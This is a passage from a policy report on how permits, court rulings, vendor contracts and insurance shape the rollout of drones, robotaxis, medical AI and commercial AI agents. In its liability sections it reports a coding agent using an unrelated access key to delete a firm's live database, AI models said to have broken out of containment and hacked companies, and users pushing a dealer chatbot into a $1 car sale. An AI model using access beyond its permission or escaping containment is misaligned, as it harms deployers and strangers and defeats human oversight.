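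The final rule may not bring mass delivery quickly either. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call it only a starting point for commercial scale. The FAA is also planning new trials at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*). Fourteen years after Congress gave its instruction, a company that wants to fly drones beyond the operator's sight still has to negotiate its own permission. Of these technologies, long-distance drones provide the strongest evidence that permits can delay deployment by years.

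### What driverless-car companies expected

Companies were just as hopeful about driverless cars. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected most Lyft rides to be in self-driving cars within five years. In 2018 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, announced an order for up to 20,000 cars and said they could provide a million rides a day.

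Ford gave up on its driverless venture in 2022 without launching the car, and human drivers still provide most Lyft rides. Waymo has done far better, but it remains well short of its own figure. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo gave more than half a million rides a week, or a little over 70,000 a day.

If permits were the main reason for these failures, driverless cars should have arrived much earlier in states that required few or none. The comparison is possible because the federal government mostly regulates how companies build cars, while states decide who or what may drive them.

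California's permit rules for driverless cars are among the strictest. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, for testing without one, and for deployment. Companies also need approval from the state's utilities commission to carry passengers. The commission first made rules for free pilot rides and later added rules for charging fares (CPUC, 2026). Thirty-six companies hold permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, but the California State Assembly describes Waymo as the only autonomous vehicle company with a deployment permit.

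Arizona required very little of autonomous vehicle companies. *Welcome to the Arizona Model*, a paper that promotes the state's approach, notes that autonomous vehicles have used its roads since 2015. It says the wait from proposal to road in California is over two years because several agencies have to negotiate with each other.

### Unready cars or withheld permission?

Waymo nevertheless did not open its driverless service to the public in Phoenix until 2020. For five years it had access to a large, sunny city with wide streets and a supportive governor, but the service was not ready. Permits therefore explain almost none of the delay up to 2020.

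Permits did not hold back driverless trucks in Texas either. A 2017 state law let driverless vehicles operate if they had insurance, registration and a recording device and could obey traffic law. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, planned to start hauling freight there without drivers by the end of 2024 but postponed the launch to April 2025. No official had told Aurora to wait. According to International Business Times' *Autonomous Truck Company Aurora Innovation Delays Launch Of Driverless Semis*, the remaining obstacles were some kinds of driving on surface streets and some construction on freeways. Even *Responsibly Ushering in Autonomous Vehicles in Texas* (Dunmoyer, 2024), which calls for laws to guide the technology, attributes its stalled development to technological hurdles.

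After 2020, permits mattered more. California's DMV had given Waymo the state's first permit to test without a driver in October 2018 (Hawkins 2018), and Waymo used it in a few towns around its headquarters. Waymo began service in San Francisco in 2022, two years after Phoenix, but could not offer paid driverless rides around the clock until a commission vote in August 2023. Waymo spent some of that time learning to drive in a denser, hillier city, so California's permits probably delayed it in San Francisco by two to three years at most.

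Waymo's driverless service grew large in California once it had permission, despite the state's strict rules. Of the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026, 55% were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, where permits were slow to get. Another 34% were in Phoenix, a smaller market where Waymo needed almost no permits.

The comparison may still understate how much strict permits can slow deployment, because Waymo could practise in Arizona while it waited for California. If every state had copied California, Waymo would have gained driverless experience more slowly. By 2025 companies had many states to choose from. *25 States Where Substantially Similar Authorizations are Law*, a list prepared for a Maryland bill, includes California, Arizona and Texas.

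Federal safety standards gave companies another reason to wait, but companies could design around them. The standards were written for human drivers and assume that a car has a steering wheel and pedals. The federal road safety agency can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. General Motors asked for an exemption for cars without these controls in 2018 and again in 2022, and never got a decision. Waymo avoided the problem by fitting its sensors to ordinary cars and leaving the steering wheel in place.

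### Losing a permit

A state can withdraw permission quickly, as California did with Cruise, GM's driverless-car company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state's DMV suspended Cruise's permits, judging the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety.

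Cruise's driverless service in California ended that day. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars everywhere else, including in Arizona and Texas, which had not ordered it to. GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. Losing the permit hurt Cruise badly, but a company with a better car and a more candid account of the crash might have recovered.

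Waymo's weekly rides meanwhile grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, which suggested that a million a week was likely by early 2026 if the growth continued. But after growing 25-fold in those two years, rides only about doubled in the next year and a half.

Hardware may be part of the reason. A 2026 recall covered about 4,000 Waymo cars. If that was most of the fleet, Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about 18 per car per day, and doubling the rides would take nearly twice as many cars. A software-only AI agent does not need a larger fleet to grow, so it could spread faster than robotaxis after getting a permit.

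### How safe the cars are, and where

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets. Over 271 million miles, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo has an interest in these figures, but outsiders have found much the same. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, removed duplicates and trivial scrapes from the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute also warned that the federal reporting system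 is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, because companies do not have to disclose how many miles their cars drive.

Neither study covers enough miles to show much about deaths. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so even 271 million miles would normally involve only about three deaths.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways. In May 2026 the company took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because they handled construction zones badly. SFist (2026) adds that a day earlier Waymo had suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather, after some cars drove into flooded areas. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the 4,000-car recall followed 13 incidents at closed freeway construction zones and was the fleet's sixth.

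The problem recurred after Waymo's cars returned to the freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo pointed out that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. But Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also stopped freeway rides in other states, where California's order did not apply.

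Waymo's own decision in Phoenix and Miami suggests that freeway rides were missing in California because the cars were not ready, rather than because of the regulator. The ban may still outlast the technical problem, since it won't end until the DMV is satisfied.

### Cities that keep working robotaxis out

In other places the main obstacle is political. Waymo's cars have been mapping Chicago's streets since February 2026, but humans still drive them. Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*, writes that a bill for a limited pilot programme was stuck in an Illinois House committee. Unions strongly oppose the bill, and one estimates that each driverless car replaces about four human jobs.

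New York City is also closed to Waymo, which *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes to the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a plan to legalise driverless ride services after objections from labour leaders, including leaders of a union representing more than 70,000 app drivers.

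These cases support the earlier prediction that workers who can see a machine taking their jobs will use the rules to keep it out. Drivers are not the well-connected professionals that prediction was about, which suggests that organisation can matter more than status. Winter driving is also difficult in all three places, and Waymo is surveying Chicago with a model built for it, but snow does not justify forbidding robotaxis in summer.

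Political opposition is also local. Waymo ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026, so opposition in New York, Boston and Chicago limits where the service can operate more than it slows its growth elsewhere. Scott Alexander's estimate that regulation delayed Waymo by about five years looks too high for Phoenix and San Francisco but may turn out too low for New York.

State rules have also converged as the technology improved. Texas now requires commercial operators to get state authorisation, with enforcement from 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026). California's new rules, by contrast, let driverless trucks apply for permits for the first time, and set stricter tests of whether a vehicle is ready, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight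 and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### Insurance and lawsuits on the road

Insurance does not seem to have limited how fast driverless cars were deployed anywhere. Many states require it, but companies that could spend billions on development could easily buy the policies or set the money aside. PropertyCasualty360 (2023) lists a minimum of $5 million in California, $2 million in Alabama and none in Colorado. Texas requires standard liability cover.

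Lawsuits have mattered much less than permits and crashes. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber settled with some of her family within two weeks. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and Uber sold its driverless unit in 2020. Cruise reportedly paid the woman its car dragged between $8 million and $12 million, roughly a thousandth of what GM spent on Cruise.

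Uber and Cruise both had rich owners, so small companies might have fared worse. Robotaxis also avoid a dispute that is likely with AI agents, over whether the developer or the deployer is to blame. Waymo develops the driving system and runs the service, so it cannot easily blame a separate deployer, and an insurer has only one company to assess.

### Medical devices

A driverless-car company that dislikes California's rules can start in Texas instead, but medical device makers can't choose between states because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices nationwide.

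The FDA asks for more evidence for riskier medical devices. Makers of many moderate-risk devices use 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If no similar product exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category of device that rivals can later cite when they seek 510(k) clearance. The riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

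The economist Ariel Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first medical device of its kind spent 34% longer in premarket approval than the devices that followed it, or an extra 7.2 months. These figures imply a wait of about 28 months for a first entrant and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that the extra 7.2 months costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market.

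Stern found that technological novelty explained little of why first entrants waited longer. Review times fell substantially once the FDA had published objective guidelines on the evidence it wanted for a type of device. Much of the extra wait therefore seems to come from officials and companies working out which tests to run, and clear standards can shorten it without loosening the requirements for approval. The FAA's small-drone rule had a similar effect when it replaced thousands of separate exemptions.

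Stern's 7.2 months captures only part of the burden of needing a permit. It leaves out the years a company may spend on clinical trials before it applies, and the followers in the comparison also needed approval. Small firms were also less likely to be first into a new device market, which fits the idea that the wait is hardest for them. Some of their inventions may never have reached the FDA.

### An AI test that few clinics used

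Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. Doctors can usually prevent the blindness if they catch the damage early, but many people with diabetes miss the regular eye examinations they should have. IDx, a company founded by the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, built an AI system that could screen for the damage in an ordinary clinic. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the system decides whether the patient should see a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the images.

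IDx tested its system on 900 people at ten primary care sites in 2017. The system detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. IDx applied to the FDA through the De Novo route in January 2018. The agency authorised the system three months later, in April, but IDx had already spent years discussing with officials what its trial should show.

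The test was the first of its kind that the FDA had allowed to make such a decision without a doctor, but few clinics used it. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports 15,097 claims for automatic diabetic-eye screening in a large billing database up to June 2023, including claims for both IDx's product and its competitors. The database does not contain every claim, and some clinics may have used the test without billing for it, but even ten times as many claims would be few compared with the about 38 million Americans who have diabetes.

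Payment explains part of this. American doctors bill insurers with standard codes, and this test had no code of its own until January 2021, almost three years after authorisation. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, set a national rate for it only in 2022. In effect, clinics needed a second official decision before the test could cover its costs.

Even with a billing code, a small clinic can find it difficult to recover the cost of the camera. Suppose the camera and its installation cost $15,000 and the clinic keeps $20 per test after paying its staff and the AI company. It would have to test 750 patients to recover its money, which would take almost four years at 200 suitable patients a year. Meanwhile, much of the benefit goes to patients, who keep their sight, and to insurers, who avoid paying for later treatment.

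Clinics also have to fit the test into an appointment, retake blurred photographs, and make sure that patients with a positive result see a specialist. The test works well when somebody handles these tasks. In a randomised trial at Johns Hopkins, published in 2024, researchers offered the test to some young people with diabetes during their usual clinic visits and referred others to an eye doctor. All of those offered the test completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred.

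Fear of liability is a less convincing explanation. IDx accepted responsibility for its system's diagnoses and carried malpractice insurance for them, so a clinic that used the test as intended faced less liability risk than with most new technology. An earlier version went on sale in Europe in 2013, under a lighter approval process, but did not become routine there either.

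## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

IDx could accept responsibility for its eye test because the test does one job. Companies that sell general-purpose agents rarely do the same. Suppose a small wholesaler's purchasing agent orders 50,000 cases of wine at $20 each instead of 500, turning a $10,000 bill into a $1 million one. Or suppose a shop's service agent offers a customer a discount the shop never approved. The loss could fall on the business that deployed the agent, the company that developed it, or the other party to the deal.

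### Must the business honour the deal?

American law answered much of this question before language models existed. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under the Act, as Proskauer explains, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because the parties made it electronically, provided both agreed to deal that way. Under Section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without human review, which describes the wholesaler's purchasing agent well. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that the Act applies to purchases by today's AI agents, including mistaken purchases.

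In law, an agent is normally a person or company that acts for another, and software is neither. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) gives the example of a dog that fetches beer for its owner. The dog is not a legal agent, but the owner has to pay even for beer runs he never authorised, because the dog is his instrument for making contracts. For a chatbot, the test is whether customers reasonably understand that the company has authorised it to make deals.

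A customer usually cannot enforce a bargain that they knew was a mistake. Haykel describes how users got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Tahoe worth about $70,000 for $1. No reasonable buyer would have taken that offer seriously. An 80% discount is harder to judge, since shops hold clearance sales. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites a February 2026 question on a British legal forum about a customer who ordered more than £8,000 of goods at an 80% discount that a chat assistant made up. The paper argues that courts should hold businesses to such offers under the doctrine of apparent authority, which makes a company responsible for a representative it allows to appear authorised.

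The wholesaler's case also depends on what its supplier knew. A salesperson who had never sold it more than 600 cases should probably have asked about an order for 50,000. If the supplier's own software accepted the order, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020. A fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had caused trading programs to make sales at about 250 times the market price, and the seller sued after the exchange reversed the trades. Because the programs only followed fixed instructions, most of the judges looked at what the seller's programmer had known when writing them, and ruled for the seller. That approach suits AI agents poorly, because an agent's programmer may not know what it will buy.

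Sellers face some risk too. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent books a flight that meets all of a traveller's instructions but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could dispute the payment as unauthorised because a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* warns retailers that they may not be able to enforce every purchase an agent makes, and may have to bear the cost during a dispute.

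A Chinese court has refused to enforce an AI system's promise. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot offered compensation if it was wrong and suggested a lawsuit. According to Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that an AI system cannot itself make binding promises and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make any on the company's behalf. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* notes that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final. A shop's service agent quoting the shop's own prices looks much more authorised than a general chatbot making an absurd offer, as in Liang's case.

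### When an agent misleads a customer

A customer can sometimes recover money without proving a contract on the terms the agent stated. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024 as a case of negligent misrepresentation, according to Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*. The airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot's statements about bereavement fares accurate. Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* reports that Air Canada argued the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal replied that it was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises*). Jake Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

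A German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, went further on 12 May 2026. A cosmetic medicine practice's chatbot had falsely told patients that its two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the court treated these answers as the practice's own misleading advertising. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the practice would have been responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data, so taking care would not have been a defence. However, the claimant, a consumer association, sought an order to stop the statements, not damages. The ruling was not final as of June, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

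Another German court held Google liable in June 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the court rejected Google's defence that users could check the answers themselves. These courts and the Canadian tribunal held each company responsible for its own statements to the public, without having to treat software as an employee.

Some American states have also ruled out blaming the software. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. Utah's consumer protection director told KSL that "the chatbot did it" would not excuse deceptive practices (*What is a company's obligation when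 AI chatbot makes a promise*). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission refuses to treat agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026).

Negligence may be easy to prove if a shop let its agent offer unlimited discounts, because a limit would have been easy to set. It is much harder to prove if an agent does something that no sensible precaution would have prevented. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability in such cases. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may still see an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards.

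The law is least settled on harm to strangers. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear legal answer after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of containment and hacked other companies. A hacked company may have no contract with whoever ran the model, and no statement from the model to rely on.

### Suing the company behind the software

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. Every company turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. American employment discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because Workday's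 software allegedly helped make the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claims against Workday proceed as a nationwide collective action, and Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. On 22 June 2026 she allowed claims under California law to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that, if the allegations are true, Workday would be liable under that law for its own part in the hiring, whether or not its customers were also liable. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July that Lin had refused to let Workday appeal mid-case. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

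Workday could object that a legal agent works under someone else's control, whereas employers cannot see the rules Workday's software follows. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that employers keep the right to switch off features, audit results, overrule decisions or end the contract, and that this right is enough to count as control even if they never use it. Chang would hold vendors liable if their software takes part in the decision, but not if they only supply a tool, such as a database that doesn't score candidates. On that view, a vendor's liability would grow as employers let its agents decide more. But the argument depends on the wording of discrimination law, so it does not help the wholesaler with its wine.

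In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, judges treated the user as the one who acted. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon. It sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. A district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon on 9 March 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

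On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that the Act punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission, that the assistant is a tool and not a person, and that the customer is the one using it to access Amazon. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's next attempt to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Neither decision is a final judgment on Amazon's claims.

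The August ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does, according to a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* on Eric Goldman's blog. The result might also be different for an agent that contacted Amazon from its developer's own servers. Websites can still enforce their terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite the data company hiQ, which won a similar anti-hacking argument against LinkedIn but later accepted a $500,000 judgment against it in the same case, after a court found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

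The wholesaler could instead claim that its purchasing agent was a defective product. Haykel notes that American courts have usually treated software as a service, to which product liability does not apply. That may be changing, as in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI over the design of its chatbot after a teenager's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. But American courts generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, which they leave to contract law. A patient injured by a prescribing agent might therefore have a product liability claim against the agent's developer even if the wholesaler has none against the developer of its purchasing agent.

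### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union is making such injury claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including cloud software, is a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was not careless, and it remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. The maker of a defective component, which could be an AI model inside another company's agent, may be liable too. Neither can use a contract to escape liability to the victim.

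Victims will often struggle to show what went wrong inside an AI agent. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if it refuses. The court can also presume the defect, or its link to the injury, if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses. The directive would therefore not help the wholesaler or a customer who overpaid because of a chatbot's bad advice.

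In September 2022 the European Commission made a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who have to prove fault, including those harmed by careless deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Negligence claims over AI agents still fall under the separate laws of 27 countries. The EU's AI Act, covered in a later section, regulates AI systems but does not give victims a general right to compensation.

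Andrea Bertolini, a law professor at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, expects the EU's revised Product Liability Directive to change little. In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, he argued that it keeps the basic design of the old directive, which victims seldom used. Victims still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between the two. He would prefer making a single operator strictly liable for harm from a high-risk system, so that victims know whom to sue and don't have to prove a defect.

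He may be too pessimistic about injuries. Developers and deployers hold the records of what an agent did, so forcing them to disclose those records could decide a case. But many of agents' business errors, such as wrong orders and wrong prices, only cost money. The directive changes nothing for those errors, however generously courts apply it.

### What vendors' contracts leave to the deployer

The wholesaler's best remaining option is a claim under its contract with the company that sold it the agent, but it will probably recover little. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that vendors usually supply software "as is", without promising that it is accurate or fit for any purpose. Their contracts often exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and cap liability for other losses at the fees the customer has paid.

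Suppose the wholesaler pays $2,000 a month for its agent and loses $495,000 by reselling the 49,500 surplus cases at half price. If the vendor caps its liability at 12 months' fees, as OpenAI does, the wholesaler could recover at most $24,000, or about 5% of its loss. A large retailer that paid $1 million a year in fees could recover all of a $495,000 loss under the same cap, if it could show that the vendor was at fault and that no exclusion applied.

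Copyright claims remain the main exception, though vendors usually attach conditions to their promise to pay. Copyright is an easier risk for vendors to take on because they chose the training data and their lawyers can prepare one defence for thousands of customers. The damage a purchasing agent can do depends more on the customer, who decides which accounts it can use and how much it can spend. That is a reasonable argument for making deployers bear some of the risk. But Clifford Chance point out that the vendor largely controls whether the agent behaves properly within those limits, and the contracts leave the deployer with that risk too.

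One accident can involve several contracts of this kind. In April 2026 a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Brinsa, the agent ran into a login problem, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage that held the firm's live database. PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or the cloud provider could be responsible. Clifford Chance lists a coding agent deleting a database among its examples of losses that standard contracts exclude.

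If the shop's agent misleads 500 customers, the shop may have to compensate all of them and then recover only a small part of the cost from the vendor. CSIS adds that deployers in turn shift some of the risk to consumers, presumably through their own terms, although consumer law limits this.

Small deployers are in the weakest position. Clifford Chance think customers who spend heavily may be able to negotiate higher caps and wider indemnities, but buyers of off-the-shelf agents may not. Small firms are also less likely to have a lawyer read the contract before something goes wrong. A loss of $495,000 could put the wholesaler out of business.

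### Do deployers fear unclear law or clear liability?

Lawyers and insurers disagree about how unclear the law is. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, thinks there is hardly any dispute over the legal principle that agents are tools and their owners answer for them. He argues that the unsettled question is how to price the risk. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) calls the legal question wide open. Li is mostly right about bad deals and false statements, where the business that used the agent will usually pay, but PYMNTS has the better case on harm to strangers and on how much developers owe.

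Making the law clearer could lead some firms to stop using agents. In the earlier example of a clinic, expected liability was $20,000 if the clinic paid for 10% of the agent's harm and $120,000 if it paid for 60%. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is $70,000, so a clinic that cares only about averages would use an agent that otherwise gains it $100,000. If a court then settles on 60%, the clinic would lose $20,000 by continuing, so it stops using an agent it would have kept if the law had stayed unclear.

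Uncertainty itself can still deter firms. The clinic might hold off because it could not survive the worse outcome, or because a ruling is due soon and the agent is expensive to install. Neither reason matters much for a cheap service agent that a shop can switch off in an afternoon.

Clear liability does not always deter firms from deploying AI agents either. In 2026, more than two years after *Moffatt*, a BMW dealer in Toronto was letting a chatbot negotiate with customers over used cars. The chatbot offered one man about C$27,000 for his X3 because it had confused the amount he still owed on the car with the price the dealer would pay. The Drive's *BMW dealer forced to pay $5,000 extra for used X3* reports that the dealer honoured the offer after CBC News got in touch. One case proves little, but many businesses could afford to risk a C$5,000 mistake.

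When the possible losses are larger, Clifford Chance advises businesses to limit what their agents can do and have a person review important decisions. If the wholesaler made its agent ask permission for any order above 1,000 cases, the most the agent could overspend on one order would fall from $990,000 to $10,000, and it could still place routine orders by itself. Clear liability will therefore probably keep people in charge of large and unusual decisions long after agents have taken over the small ones.

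## Will insurers cover AI agents?

The wholesaler in the earlier example lost $495,000 on surplus wine and could recover at most $24,000 from the company that sold it the agent. It might recover more from its own insurer, but insurers are still deciding how much of this risk to accept.

### Nine tests of an insurable risk

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed nine tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, judged that generative AI, the technology behind today's agents, fails three of them.

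| Test | What insurers need | Problem with generative AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell chance failures from built-in faults | Not failed |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case they can pay for | One fault could disrupt many firms | Failed |
| Average loss | Typical claims of moderate size | Fines and damaged reputations can be very costly | Failed |
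| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate the odds | Little data so far, though enough losses should follow in the medium term | Not failed |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers struggle to check how firms manage their AI | Failed |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers claims and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms most | Not failed |
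| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to satisfy customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | Not failed |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | AI can produce harmful or biased content | Not failed |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law on what they may cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | Not failed |

CSIS gives two versions of the list of failures, one that includes average loss and one that replaces it with loss frequency. The Geneva Association (2025) lists average loss in its own summary.

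The association calls its ratings subjective, and they apply to generative AI as a whole. It considers older, narrower AI fairly insurable because it does one defined task and fails more predictably. An agent can run on a generative model and still have a narrow job. If a shop's software limits its agent to 200 refunds a day of at most $100 each, the agent cannot pay out more than $20,000 a day in refunds, however badly the model performs.

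The problem with average loss also looks less serious when insurers consider one kind of agent at a time. CSIS argues that AI losses have no typical size, and lists the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But these losses come from four different risks, and an insurer pricing a shop's service agent would look mainly at losses like Air Canada's and could leave copyright and fraud to other policies.

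Information asymmetry is harder to deal with. An insurer that cannot tell careful firms from careless ones will tend to attract the careless. In the Geneva Association's survey, firms that had already had a serious AI incident tended to be more interested in insurance. This may be a hint of the problem, but those firms may simply have learned what an incident costs.

### Why shared models are expensive to insure

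In the earlier example, 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. Average claims are the same whether the firms' agents fail independently or all at once, but the insurer needs far more capital in reserve if they fail together.

Suppose the insurer must be able to pay the claims of the worst year in 200, the standard in European Union rules, and investors want 10% a year on the capital it holds beyond average claims. Ignoring office costs, the premium then has to cover average claims plus that return. The table compares firms whose agents fail independently, firms split equally among three models, and firms that all use one model. Each shared model has a 1% chance per year of a fault that hits every firm using it.

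| 1,000 firms | Independent failures | Three shared models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in the worst year in 200 | $19 million | $333 million | $1 billion |
| Extra capital needed | $9 million | $323 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.9 million | $32 million | $99 million |
| Premium per firm | $10,900 | $42,300 | $109,000 |

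Few firms would pay $109,000 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The insurer in this example knows the odds exactly, so the price isn't a result of greed or ignorance.

Finding more customers would not help much. If *n* firms each have a chance *p* of a claim, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two firms' claims, the standard deviation of total claims, as a share of their average, is

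√[ ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*) ]

With independent claims, *ρ* is zero and the result falls from 31% to 3% as *n* grows from 1,000 firms to 100,000. With a correlation of only 0.05, it falls from 225% to 223%, so an insurer with a hundred times as many customers has almost as much risk for each dollar of claims.

The market for agents is closest to the table's middle column, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concludes that this concentration is the only genuinely new obstacle to insuring AI.

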